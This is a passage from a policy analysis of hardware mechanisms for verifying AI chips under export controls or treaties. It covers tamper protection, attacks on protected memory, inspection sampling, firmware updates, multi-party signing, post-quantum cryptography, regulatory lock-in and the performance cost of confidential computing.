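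*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI data centres from attackers, including states, tells buyers to ask for tamper protection while a chip is still being designed. Makers can add an enclosure later, but not defences inside the silicon. A maker who rushes the design and leaves those defences out will have to wait for another generation of chips to add them.

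### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

In 2025, academic researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on the protected memory that confidential computing relies on in current server processors. Both require access to the machine itself and can expose data the processor is supposed to keep secret.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both to a shared weakness in how the processors encrypt their main memory. The same data in the same place looks the same each time it is encrypted, so an observer can learn things that good encryption would hide. Engineers would have to change the encryption circuits to fix this. Intel once sold a version for consumer machines that varied the encryption with every write, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware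 fix is not realistic as of 2026.

On Intel's server processors, an attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge them. The attacks did not target GPUs, and a location check signed by a key inside a GPU does not depend directly on the host's memory. Workload reports are more exposed because, according to *Technical Options*, Nvidia's confidential computing relied on a protected environment in the host processor and was not claimed to withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

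Sakurai's defence checks who runs the machine. A data centre's operator signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation report, then confirms that the operator has certified the identity number in it. An attacker with a processor on a workbench can no longer pass it off as a machine in a guarded data centre, even with a stolen signing key. The operator can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

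The design depends on an honest operator who keeps attackers away from the machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access. The design suits a customer who trusts a large cloud company. It does not protect against a government that runs the data centre, because that government would be certifying machines its own engineers had opened.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what rival states would need. Its members, who do not have to trust each other, jointly keep a register of processors and their locations. Registering a machine involves costly measures, such as members witnessing it in person, and new entries need a majority vote. Sakurai presents this as a drawback compared with a cheap certificate. For states that suspect each other, however, the register's value would come from the witnesses.

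### What an attack costs for each chip

Suppose a state holds 20,000 monitored chips that cost $30,000 each, or $600 million in total. Laboratory work on every chip at $5,000 apiece would cost it $100 million. It could instead spend $50 million once to develop a class break, an attack it could then repeat on each chip for almost nothing. These prices are made up, because nobody has published real ones, but they show how the number of chips affects which attack is cheaper.

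| Chips held | Value of the chips | Attack at $5,000 a chip | Class break costing $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $300 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 20,000 | $600 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | $500 million | $50 million |

A smuggler with 1,000 chips would not pay for the class break, which costs more than the chips. For a state with 100,000 chips, the class break costs $500 per chip. The cost of either attack would not deter the state with 20,000 chips, since even the laboratory work adds only a sixth to the price of each chip, and the state may have no other way to buy them. To deter such a state, the designers would need to make each chip cost far more than $5,000 to open and make a class break extremely unlikely.

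A tamper-responsive enclosure raises the cost of each usable chip by destroying some chips during tampering. If half of the 20,000 chips destroyed themselves, the state would spend $100 million on laboratory work and lose chips worth $300 million. It would have 10,000 usable chips at an extra cost of $40,000 each, more than it originally paid for them.

Opening the chips in a laboratory would also be slow. If each chip needed two days at a specialised workstation and the state had 20 workstations, opening them all would take about five and a half years. That is longer than the working life of an AI chip, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years. Ansari similarly concludes that it is economically implausible for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually.

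This protection disappears if the chips share a secret. A laboratory that extracts a common key from one chip can imitate them all, so the 5,000-dollar attack becomes a class break. *Technical Options* gives a related example, in which a chip depends on firmware that it can decrypt only while its enclosure is intact. If every chip uses the same firmware, an attacker needs to obtain it only once, and a disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

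If each chip has a different key, an attacker who opens one and extracts its key can imitate only that chip. The verifier can revoke the key without affecting anyone else, and may notice if the same identity answers from two places. The keys are still vulnerable if anyone stores copies of them all together. Sakurai notes that the makers of server processors know each chip's signing key or the secret behind it, so a spy who stole those records might not need to open any chips in a laboratory.

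Unique keys also do not prevent an attacker from reusing a method. If a flaw lets anyone extract a key in ten minutes with cheap equipment, 20,000 different keys will only slow the attacker down. A flaw that someone can exploit without touching the chip would be worse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several designs, so that one discovery affects only some chips. If the 20,000 chips were divided equally among four designs, the $50 million would buy access to 5,000 of them. But the verifier would have four designs to check, with fewer specialists looking at each.

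Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is interference in the supply chain. An agent who inserts a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging can affect an entire production run before any chip reaches a customer. No enclosure would detect this, because the agent doesn't have to open it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Baker and colleagues also want verification that works from outside the chip, partly because states may have to replace AI chips if their security features prove unsound.

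### Whether it is enough to catch the tampering

Ansari argues that a treaty can work with hardware that a state is able to open, as long as the hardware shows when this has happened, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals and inspections at nuclear sites. O'Gara and colleagues, following Aarne, distinguish owners who will spend heavily to cheat without being caught from owners who don't care whether anyone finds out. Tamper evidence works well against a government that wants to stay in the agreement, but much less well against one that is ready to expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

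Seals and cameras are available now, and many data centres already have cameras. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments gave them access. *Technical Options* mentions that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. But it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

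Random inspection uses this. Suppose that the owner has altered 200 of the 20,000 chips, or 1 per cent, and an inspector picks 300 at random. Each chip picked has a 99 per cent chance of being unaltered, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one altered chip. The next table also shows how long the altered chips would need to reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 operations, at 10^15 operations a second each.

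| Chips altered | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 579 days |
| 200 | 95% | 58 days |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 12 days |

An owner who alters only 20 chips will probably escape one inspection. But the forbidden run would take more than a year and a half on so few chips, and six inspections with fresh samples during that time would have an 84 per cent chance of picking an altered chip. An owner who alters 1,000 is almost certain to be caught at the next inspection, though the run may already be finished. Inspection alone therefore suits agreements in which the parties can respond after a violation. If a single run could do irreversible harm, they would also need a way to stop it.

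These figures assume that inspectors recognise an altered chip on sight. If they notice only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of catching an owner with 200 altered chips falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and they would need a sample of about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. If the tampering leaves no trace, a larger sample makes no difference. Inspectors could cut open some of the chips to examine them more closely, but destroying 300 would cost $9 million per inspection. They must also choose the sample themselves from a complete list of the owner's chips, because the owner may have hidden some outside the building.

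Inspection would also help with export enforcement. If a smuggler used a chip's stolen key to fake its location, an auditor who visited the data centre where the chip was supposed to be and asked to see it would find it missing, without needing to detect any tampering. A seal on the smuggled chip would be useless because no inspector would ever see it. Only a tamper-responsive design could stop the new owner from altering the chip.

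### Evidence that a design is good enough

The most useful figure would be the money and time needed to open the hundredth chip. Opening the first includes months of learning, and published demonstrations usually stop there. A team with a good laboratory and plenty of sample chips should report how much money and time it spent developing the method and opening each further chip, how many chips it destroyed, and whether anything it learned worked on chips it had not opened. A state could not quickly convert a large fleet if each further chip still took days of expert work. The design would have failed if each further chip cost only a few dollars to open, however difficult the first break had been.

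Inspectors need their own test, which should measure how many chips they identify correctly in an unlabeled mixture of altered and untouched ones. The sampling calculation depends on that number, and a guess could make an inspection regime look much stronger than it is. The people altering the chips should know exactly what the inspectors will look for, as a government's engineers probably would.

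False alarms are easier to measure. If 3,000 chips with enclosures ran normally for a year without a false alarm, the operator could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one per thousand chips a year. A cloud company could run this trial without a state laboratory, and buyers would probably want the result before they accepted an enclosure that might destroy a working chip.

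Public tests cannot show everything a state could do to a chip, because states keep their best methods secret. Rival governments could partly address this by giving each other sample chips for their own laboratories to attack before either relied on the design. A government that found a weakness might hide it and use it later, so its approval would prove little to the other side. But each government would learn whether its own experts could tamper with the chips, which is a reasonable guide to what the other side's experts could do. If its experts succeeded with few resources and left no trace, it should not accept the chips as evidence of its rival's compliance.

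## What can be changed after the chips have shipped

When someone finds a weakness in a verification feature, the damage depends on whether the maker can repair chips it has already sold. Critics of rushing these features fear lock-in, where a poor design persists because too many chips, programs and rules depend on it. But some parts of a verification mechanism are much easier to replace than others.

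### How fast each part can change

| Part | Who changes it | Rough time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's servers | Whoever runs them | Days | Customers' software may stop working |
| Keys and certificates | The issuer, by revoking old ones and issuing new ones | Days to weeks | The verifier has to check for revocations |
| Firmware | The maker signs an update and the owner installs it | Weeks to months | The owner may refuse |
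| Plug-in modules | A technician swaps them | Months | Someone needs access to the machine |
| Boot code and memory-encryption circuits | The maker, in a new generation of chips | About three years | Old chips keep the flaw |

The three-year estimate comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which cites reports that Nvidia needs about that long to bring a major design change to market, though Nvidia does not publish its schedules. The other times are rough judgements.

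On 5 August 2025, Nvidia updated the server that tells verifiers whether a chip's certificate is still valid. The new version no longer accepted the old form of login, so customers had to move to newer verification software. From 15 August, Nvidia required an access key for all its attestation services. Neither change required modifying the chips. The time limit in a location check would also be stored on a server, so a badly chosen limit could be corrected within a week of someone noticing it.

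Servers also hold the list of measurements that count as good, and a genuine chip that nobody has attacked can fail to match it. Nvidia repairs some of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, by burning fuses that switch off a faulty memory channel. According to Nvidia's advisory on these repairs, this changes the hardware measurements and can make attestation fail with some driver versions. If a licence depended on the same check, the repair could stop the chip from working.

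Nvidia's certificate service has covered H100 keys since July 2023, so a verifier can check whether Nvidia has revoked a particular chip's certificate. Revocation can be slow because, as Sakurai notes, someone must first report a compromised machine to the maker, which may then take time to act. A chip can get a replacement certificate only if it can obtain a new key. On current server processors, the attestation key changes with every update to the trusted firmware, so a stolen key stops working once verifiers require the newer version. That does not help if the thief also has the factory secret from which the chip derives its keys.

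*CVE-2018-6242*, an entry in NIST's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the boot code of some Nvidia Tegra chips released before 2016. A person with access to a device's USB port could start its recovery mode, overflow a memory buffer and run unsigned code. Nvidia could not rewrite the boot code in chips it had sold, but Cisco, which used one of these chips in its products, issued a software update that permanently disabled the recovery mode (Cisco, 2018).

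Cisco's customers wanted that route closed. Nintendo had used the same processor in its Switch console, and many owners welcomed the flaw because it let them run their own software. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet built. An AI chip's owner who wants to deceive a verifier would also welcome a flaw, and would not install a workaround voluntarily.

Plug-in modules are a useful compromise. *Technical Options* describes a standard server-management module that operators can replace, for instance to fix a security problem, without discarding the motherboard. Correcting a verification function would cost much less in such a module than in a $30,000 chip. However, the module is not on the main data path, so an attacker may find it easier to feed it false readings.

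### What happens in a signed update

Firmware is where makers would probably put a location check, so most repairs would follow this sequence:

1. The maker writes the corrected firmware, computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the maker's control.
2. The owner obtains the file and loads it. The file can arrive by any route, including a storage device carried into a data centre with no internet connection.
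3. When the chip next starts, the boot code computes the hash again and checks the signature against a public key that the factory fixed in the chip. If the check fails, the firmware does not run.
4. The boot code compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in protected memory or fuses. It refuses anything older, and the maker can raise the minimum after a successful update.
5. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. The chip signs a report of the firmware it is now running, and the verifier removes the faulty version from its list of good ones.

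Without the version check, an owner could reinstall the old firmware and exploit its flaw, because that firmware still has a genuine signature. The driver that accidentally lifted Nvidia's mining limit also spread because its signature was genuine.

Nvidia already limits firmware rollback on AI hardware. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia does not support returning to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after installing 1.8.0 for confidential computing on HGX boards with Hopper chips. Such limits can be a problem when a new version is faulty. According to the same page, version 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the system during startup in one protected mode, and Nvidia told users to install 1.7.0 instead. If a later version had a similar fault, operators who could not go back would have to wait for the next one. A careful maker therefore lets a new version run for some time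 before blocking older ones, which also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw that the new version fixes.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows that the final attestation covers both the driver and the firmware. The company's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, runs such checks daily or on demand, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that Nvidia was studying options for Hopper and older generations. A chip can therefore be updatable in principle and still lack the feature because its maker has prioritized other chips.

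Whether updates must be mandatory depends on what the feature does. *Technical Options* notes that voluntary updates are enough for reporting, because each report includes the version number of the firmware that produced it and a verifier can reject reports from old versions. A new restriction needs an update that owners cannot skip, so each licence could require a minimum firmware version for the chip to keep running.

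The length of the licence sets how long an owner can postpone a repair. With three-month licences, a chip could run with a serious flaw for up to three months after the maker released a fix. Shorter licences mean more work for operators, especially those who keep their machines off the internet. *Technical Options* suggests data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so that licences can enter a sealed data centre but nothing can leave by the same path.

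### Control of the signing key

Whoever can sign an update can repair the mechanism, but can also weaken it or give it new functions. One signed file could make every chip of a given model report a false location, or add a shutdown command to a feature that originally only answered challenges. A buyer who is satisfied with the feature as sold must therefore also trust every future holder of the signing key.

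The keys that chipmakers use to sign code are sometimes stolen. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported one case in 2022, after hackers had broken into Nvidia. The stolen certificates were for Windows software, so the theft did not let anyone alter a GPU's firmware. They had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. A stolen key is harder to block at boot, because a chip that is starting up usually has no trustworthy clock and no network connection for checking whether a key has been revoked. Makers can prepare for this by giving each chip several public keys and a fuse to retire each one, but the owner must still install the update that burns the fuse.

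An attacker could also stop the chips permanently by destroying every copy of the keys that issue licences, according to Petrie (2025) in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use a key.

Control of updates also gives the maker influence over who counts as compliant. Intel lets customers check Nvidia GPUs with a verifier on their own premises, but the verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A Chinese inspectorate with its own verifier would therefore still rely on an American company to tell it which firmware is good and which chips are genuine. According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence software also sends telemetry to a cloud service Nvidia manages and signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation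 service. That is hard to reconcile with TechCrunch's report that the tool sends no data directly to Nvidia. Nvidia's detailed description is probably the better guide, unless the version for export audits works differently.

### Updates that several states must approve

The designers of flexHEG would take the decision away from any single signer. Each device would hold a list of public keys, one for each approving party. When an update arrived, the device would count the valid signatures from different parties on the list and install the update only if there were enough of them. Engineers call this a k-of-n rule, where k is the number of signatures needed and n the number of parties. The choice of k involves a trade-off, shown here for five states:

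| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | States that must refuse in order to block an update | States that the others can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | Up to 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | Up to 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | None |

*Technical Options* allows different approval thresholds for different changes. Altering a number within an agreed range might need a small majority, while replacing the whole system might need a large one. An update could also change the list of approvers, for example to add a new state, but this would let any group with enough signatures remove everyone else. Changing the list should therefore require the highest threshold.

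The third part of the flexHEG study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes that every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire, perhaps after one month at first and after longer periods later, and the device would lock if its owner had not installed a successor. To keep a single state from stopping everyone's chips by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the current version while negotiations continued.

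A weakness of this arrangement is that two of three states could join the third in signing a stricter rule, then secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of their own data centres. Chips running on the extension could not detect that a newer rule exists. Attestation would expose the extension on declared chips, but a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them in a hidden building. The study suggests keeping each state's signing key in a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could issue two conflicting versions. It leaves the details to further research.

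A government would have good reasons to refuse foreign updates even under such a scheme:

- An update might contain a hidden way to spy on or sabotage its data centres, and its experts would have to examine the code before a deadline that other states had set.
- Other states might agree on a rule that mainly slowed the kind of chip or model it used.
- A rival that had secretly found a way round the controls could refuse to sign the next version, locking everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

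China's government has already shown this suspicion. Republic World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, at a time when nobody was requiring updates.

The safest option for such a state is a device that only verifies. If the state rejects an update, it can no longer prove its compliance in the way others expect, but its computers keep running. *International Security Applications* also discusses a rule that updates may only loosen restrictions, which owners could accept or ignore. Nobody could then force an owner to install a security fix. Another safeguard is a basic set of permitted uses that no later update could withdraw, though a flaw in that permanent part could then be repaired only if owners agreed. Rivals may have to accept such limits on repairs to get each other to install the device at all.

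### Replacing the cryptography

Signatures protect every step above, and their algorithms may need to be replaced while the mechanism is still in use. Cryptographic agility is the ability to change algorithms and keys without replacing the device.

Quantum computing is the immediate reason that chips may need a new way to check signatures after they ship. Many devices check signatures with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), and a sufficiently large quantum computer could compute an ECDSA private key from the public one. Nobody is known to have built one, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, two of them for signatures. A draft plan NIST issued that November would end the approved use of ECDSA after 2035 and deprecate its weakest versions after 2030. The US National Security Agency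 wants firmware for national security systems signed only with quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030.

The replacements are bulkier. These are the sizes for versions of roughly equal strength:

| Method | Public key, in bytes | Signature, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with a 384-bit curve | 96 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-65, NIST's general-purpose standard | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-192s, a more conservative design | 48 | 16,224 |

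A few thousand bytes add little to a firmware file, but they matter in the root of trust, where space is tight. Burning an ML-DSA-65 public key into fuses would take 15,616 bits, compared with 768 for an ECDSA key. Designers can avoid this by storing only a 384-bit hash of the key and sending the key itself with the firmware. But they still have to put the new checking code in the boot memory before the chip is made.

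ML-DSA signing would also make location checks less precise, because these checks estimate distance from response time and the signing time varies. The algorithm repeats an internal step until the result is usable, about five times on average for ML-DSA-65. A designer could have the chip and the landmark agree on a shared secret in advance, authenticated by a signature. The chip would then answer the timed challenge with a code it can compute quickly from that secret.

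Suppose, though, that the factory has given the boot code only ECDSA, and that someone later builds a quantum computer able to break it. The chip's owner, with access to that computer, could proceed as follows:

1. Take the maker's public key, which is not secret, and compute the private key.
2. Write altered firmware, give it a high version number and sign it.
3. Load it. The boot code finds a valid signature and runs it.

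By then the maker may have sent out firmware that uses ML-DSA for everything else, but the forged firmware replaces it before any of that code runs. A carefully designed chip would still measure the forged firmware and report its unfamiliar hash. But if the chip also signs its reports with ECDSA, the attacker can compute the private key for those signatures too and write whatever report the verifier expects. The maker could revoke the affected certificates, but then no chip of that design could prove anything to a verifier.

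Petrie's off-switch would spread thousands of small circuits through a chip, each of which blocks part of the chip's work unless it receives a valid licence. The public key is wired permanently into the circuits, so nobody can swap it after manufacture, but nobody can update it either. Petrie compensates by using several algorithms in different circuits, including resistant ones and some that rely on secrets shared in advance, so an attacker who broke one algorithm would still face the others. The licensing office would have to keep all of these methods working for as long as the chips were in use.

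How urgent the quantum threat is depends on when the chips will retire. A chip whose design starts in 2027 might go on sale in 2030 and retire in 2033, if it has the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. That is before NIST's proposed cut-off, so the quantum threat is a weak reason to delay a firmware location check on today's chips. But chips stay useful to smugglers and poorer data centres long after large companies have replaced them, so the threat is still a strong reason to put quantum-resistant signature checks into any new root of trust. The resistant algorithms are young and may have undiscovered flaws, but boot code that requires both an old and a new signature would stay secure as long as either algorithm remained unbroken.

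### How a rule outlives its technology

A poor design can persist even where engineers could replace every part of it, because rules and habits form around it. Petrie and colleagues note that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, so the first one would have no competitor. They also observe that early frameworks can shape a technology for decades, and treat this as a reason to start work now, but it is equally a reason to be careful about what goes into the first framework.

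Certification can make a design harder to change. A FIPS 140 certificate applies to the version that the laboratory tested. When the maker repairs a flaw, the new version may need its own approval, and a customer whose contract requires certified equipment may keep the flawed version in the meantime. The standard also changes slowly. The government approved a successor to the 2001 edition in 2019 and planned to keep certificates under the old edition active until September 2026.

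Petrie and colleagues suggest adding tamper protection and attestation requirements to FedRAMP, the programme under which the US government approves cloud services, and to the procurement of chips for high-security work. This would create a market for the features, but it would also write the first specification into many contracts that come up for renewal at different times.

Software that depends on a particular format is a more mundane obstacle. Nvidia's documentation still describes three versions of its attestation results, which use different names for many of the same checks, and programs written for an older version rely on its names. If customs agencies and cloud companies in thirty countries built systems around the first version of a location report, the chipmaker would probably have to keep producing reports in that format for years.

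Treaty text would be the hardest to revise, because changes usually require the parties' consent, and a state that benefits from a weak verification method could refuse.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how long a weakness built into hardware can last. The US government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data. It specified one algorithm with a 56-bit key, and its first edition required makers to build that algorithm in hardware. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could try every key within a day. The government reviewed the standard periodically and kept renewing it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005. By then, banks and other users had moved to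 Triple DES, which applied the same algorithm three times and so let them keep much of their equipment. NIST permitted new encryption with Triple DES until the end of 2023.

DES was a good algorithm, but its key was too short, and people pointed this out at the start. The rule specified both the algorithm and its key length, so equipment that met the rule could not be stronger. Regular reviews did not help much while replacing the equipment cost more than most users expected to lose.

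A rule can instead specify the result that chipmakers must achieve. The Chip Security Act mostly takes this approach. According to Transformer, it does not specify how makers should track their chips and accepts any method that gives the Commerce Secretary "significant confidence." A maker could replace a broken location check with a better one without waiting for Congress.

Rules of this kind are open to interpretation. Two governments may disagree for years about what counts as significant confidence, whereas anyone can check whether a device uses a 56-bit key. Companies also prefer certainty, so if the department accepts one maker's tool in the first year, the others will probably copy it, and it will become the standard without anyone having chosen it.

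A sensible compromise is to write the required result into the law or treaty and list the approved methods separately, each with an expiry date. Anyone who wants to keep an old method must then get its approval renewed, although the DES reviews show that renewal can become routine. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for treaties. It lists controlled chemicals in an annex that its members can change by a simplified procedure. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, they agreed in November 2019 to add the family of chemicals involved, and the change took effect in June 2020 without another ratification.

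### Which failures an update can repair

Makers can usually repair a location check in firmware cheaply after they have sold the chips, contrary to one premise of the case for waiting. Suppose researchers find a bug that lets an owner fake replies on 100,000 exported chips. The maker signs a corrected version, and the verifier announces that it will reject replies from the old version after 60 days. If 97 per cent of the chips update in time, investigators have the other 3,000 to ask about.

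A firmware update works even against a smuggler who was using the bug. The smuggler can keep the old firmware, but its reports no longer pass, so the verifier can see that the chip is missing. The chip keeps running in Shenzhen, since a reporting feature can inform the verifier but cannot recover the hardware.

Updates cannot fix every problem after the chips have shipped. If a flaw lies below the firmware, in the chip's root of trust, the verifier has to fall back on inspections until a new generation replaces the chips. Updating a restriction also does not help if owners can avoid installing the update. Nor can an update undo harm that has already happened, such as the theft of a list of chip locations or the copying of a model.

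Updates also stop when the maker loses interest or goes out of business, or when governments that share control stop cooperating. A rule that requires a feature should therefore require makers to support it for a stated number of years and specify who may sign fixes after that. Otherwise, a flaw that would have been easy to fix in the chip's third year may be impossible to fix in its eighth.

The Act's first regulations are due about a year after signature, too soon for makers to redesign their circuits. Any flaws in the first location checks will therefore mostly be in servers and firmware, where makers can correct them, and the greater risk of lock-in comes from the wording of the regulations. Rushing is much more dangerous with a new root of trust or guarantee processor. Makers who build one should keep the unchangeable code as short as possible and leave room for spare keys, a second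 signature algorithm and many years of version numbers, since no later update can add that room.

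## What the features cost in speed, money and engineering time

The location check is the cheapest feature to add and the easiest for makers to repair after a sale. The trade associations that oppose the Chip Security Act warn of costly on-chip mechanisms, but a signed reply every few days would not cost the same as a sealed box around each chip. Finding out where chips are should barely slow them, while protecting and monitoring the work they do can take up more than a tenth of a developer's computing power.

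### The cheapest way to check a location

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only location check would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its summary does not break the figure down. If the system used 40 landmark servers for four years, $1 million would allow $6,250 a year for each, which is plausible for a rented server but leaves nothing for staff. CBO puts the average cost of an extra export-control employee at $240,000 a year, so the whole $1 million would pay for one employee for about four years.

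The estimate therefore probably leaves out most of the human work. The chip maker has to write and test the firmware, customers have to install it, and officials have to follow up chips that fail. If 20 engineers worked on the firmware for six months at $400,000 a year each, the maker would spend $4 million, four times the IAPS total. That is still small beside the price of the chips. Suppose the true cost were $100 million, a hundred times the estimate, and the system covered a million exported chips at $30,000 each. The check would add $100 to each chip, or a third of 1 per cent. (All GPU prices in this section are assumptions.)

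The effect on speed should be smaller still. A chip that stopped completely for one second a day to answer challenges would lose about 0.001 per cent of its working time.

Inspections are the main alternative to timed replies. A cost-benefit analysis by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found timed replies more cost-effective. According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review dated the finding to September 2026 and described signal-based checks as the cheapest option. The two claims differ slightly, because a more expensive method can be more cost-effective if it catches more smuggling. CSET's summary gives no dollar figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

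Based on CBO's staff costs, sending two officials to one site for a week would cost roughly $9,200 before travel, so $1 million would pay for 108 visits. Visiting 100 data centres once a year would be affordable, but visiting them every week would cost about $48 million a year. A server can easily run checks that often. Following shipments in person is expensive too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the older practice of sending employees to accompany chips from the factory and account for every sealed crate.

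CSET nevertheless recommends adding a small number of inspections to the timed replies. An inspector can see who is using the machines and can look for unpowered chips in a warehouse, which cannot answer a server.

### The Blackwell benchmark

A report on what a chip is computing needs much more protection than a reply to a location check, and many proposals would use Nvidia's confidential computing mode to protect it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of that mode's speed.

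Asad and Grunseid used one machine with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. They tested seven models in production use and several programs for running them, and covered both training and serving (answering users' requests with a finished model). They assumed that the protection works and measured only its overhead. Both work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, though they also published results unfavorable to the technology.

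| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, with software adapted to the protected mode | 1 | Under 1% |
| Serving, with unadapted software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, a large model, with long answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| The same model with short answers | 8 | 14% |
| Training a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text | 8 | 11% longer per step |
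| Training a model that uses all of its parts | 8 | 13% longer per step |
| The same, with a more compact number format | 8 | 24% longer per step |

The serving figures measure lost output, while the training figures measure added time. Most of the serving results came from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points, but Asad and Grunseid repeated the main four-GPU and eight-GPU tests five times for each setting.

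*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar loss of 4 to 8 per cent when serving models on Nvidia's older H100, and the loss shrank as the jobs grew. In tests of Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, protection reduced output by less than 10 per cent and increased the delay before each new piece of text by less than 20 per cent.

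The lower Blackwell figures do not prove that the newer chip handles protection better, because the two teams used different software, models and baselines. Asad and Grunseid compared a protected virtual machine with an unprotected one. Chrapek and colleagues compared protected systems with programs running directly on the computer, and found that an ordinary virtual machine alone was 2 to 5 per cent slower. An operator who does not use virtual machines today might face that slowdown as well, although it may not be the same on GPUs.

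### Where the time goes

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed in protected mode. It loses time when it communicates.

**Commands from the host.** The protected mode encrypts the commands the host computer sends to the GPU. Starting one small program on the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the software started about 185 of these programs for each step of generating an answer. At about 12 extra microseconds each, these starts account for the increase Asad and Grunseid measured, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. Recording the whole sequence in advance and starting it with one command removes most of this delay.

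Software normally copies each new token (a short piece of text) back to the host while the GPU works on the next one. In protected mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish, which on one model reduced output from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. Moving the copying to a separate worker program restored nearly all of the lost speed.

**Traffic between GPUs.** When several GPUs share a job, the protected mode encrypts everything they send each other. Their connections carried 10 to 18 per cent less data, and small messages took about four times as long. Better software can reduce the traffic but can't eliminate the encryption overhead. Training slows down more than serving because GPUs that train a model together exchange large amounts of data at every step.

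Chrapek and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary processors. When they spread a model over two Intel processors in one machine, the overhead rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, partly because the link between the processors was encrypted and partly because driver software could not keep data in the memory nearest the processor using it.

Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use, but the protected mode reserved 700 megabytes of the roughly 183 gigabytes of memory on each GPU.

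A government that required the protected mode tomorrow might see operators lose a third of their output on some jobs and conclude that verification is unaffordable. Most of that loss would come from software that nobody had yet adapted. Asad and Grunseid say the main fix is not yet standard in the programs operators commonly use, and a delay of some months might be enough to avoid a misleadingly bad first impression.

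### What the slowdown means for 100,000 GPUs

In the main training test, a step took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, so the protected machine did 88.3 per cent as much work in the same time (13.95 ÷ 15.8). If a company had 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, the same 11.7 per cent loss would be equivalent to 11,700 idle GPUs, worth $351 million.

| Use of the 100,000 GPUs | Output lost | Equivalent GPUs lost | Value |
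|---|---|---|---|
| Location reply, one second a day | 0.001% | 1 | $35,000 |
| Protected serving, eight GPUs per model, long answers | 3% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| Protected training, model using some of its parts | 10% | 10,000 | $300 million |
| Protected training, model using all of its parts | 11.7% | 11,700 | $351 million |
| The same, with the compact number format | 19.4% | 19,400 | $583 million |
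| Protected serving, unadapted software | 39% | 39,000 | $1.17 billion |

To recover the lost output in the main training case, the company would have to buy about 13,300 more GPUs for $398 million. That number accounts for the new GPUs being slower too. The company would also need buildings and electricity for them.

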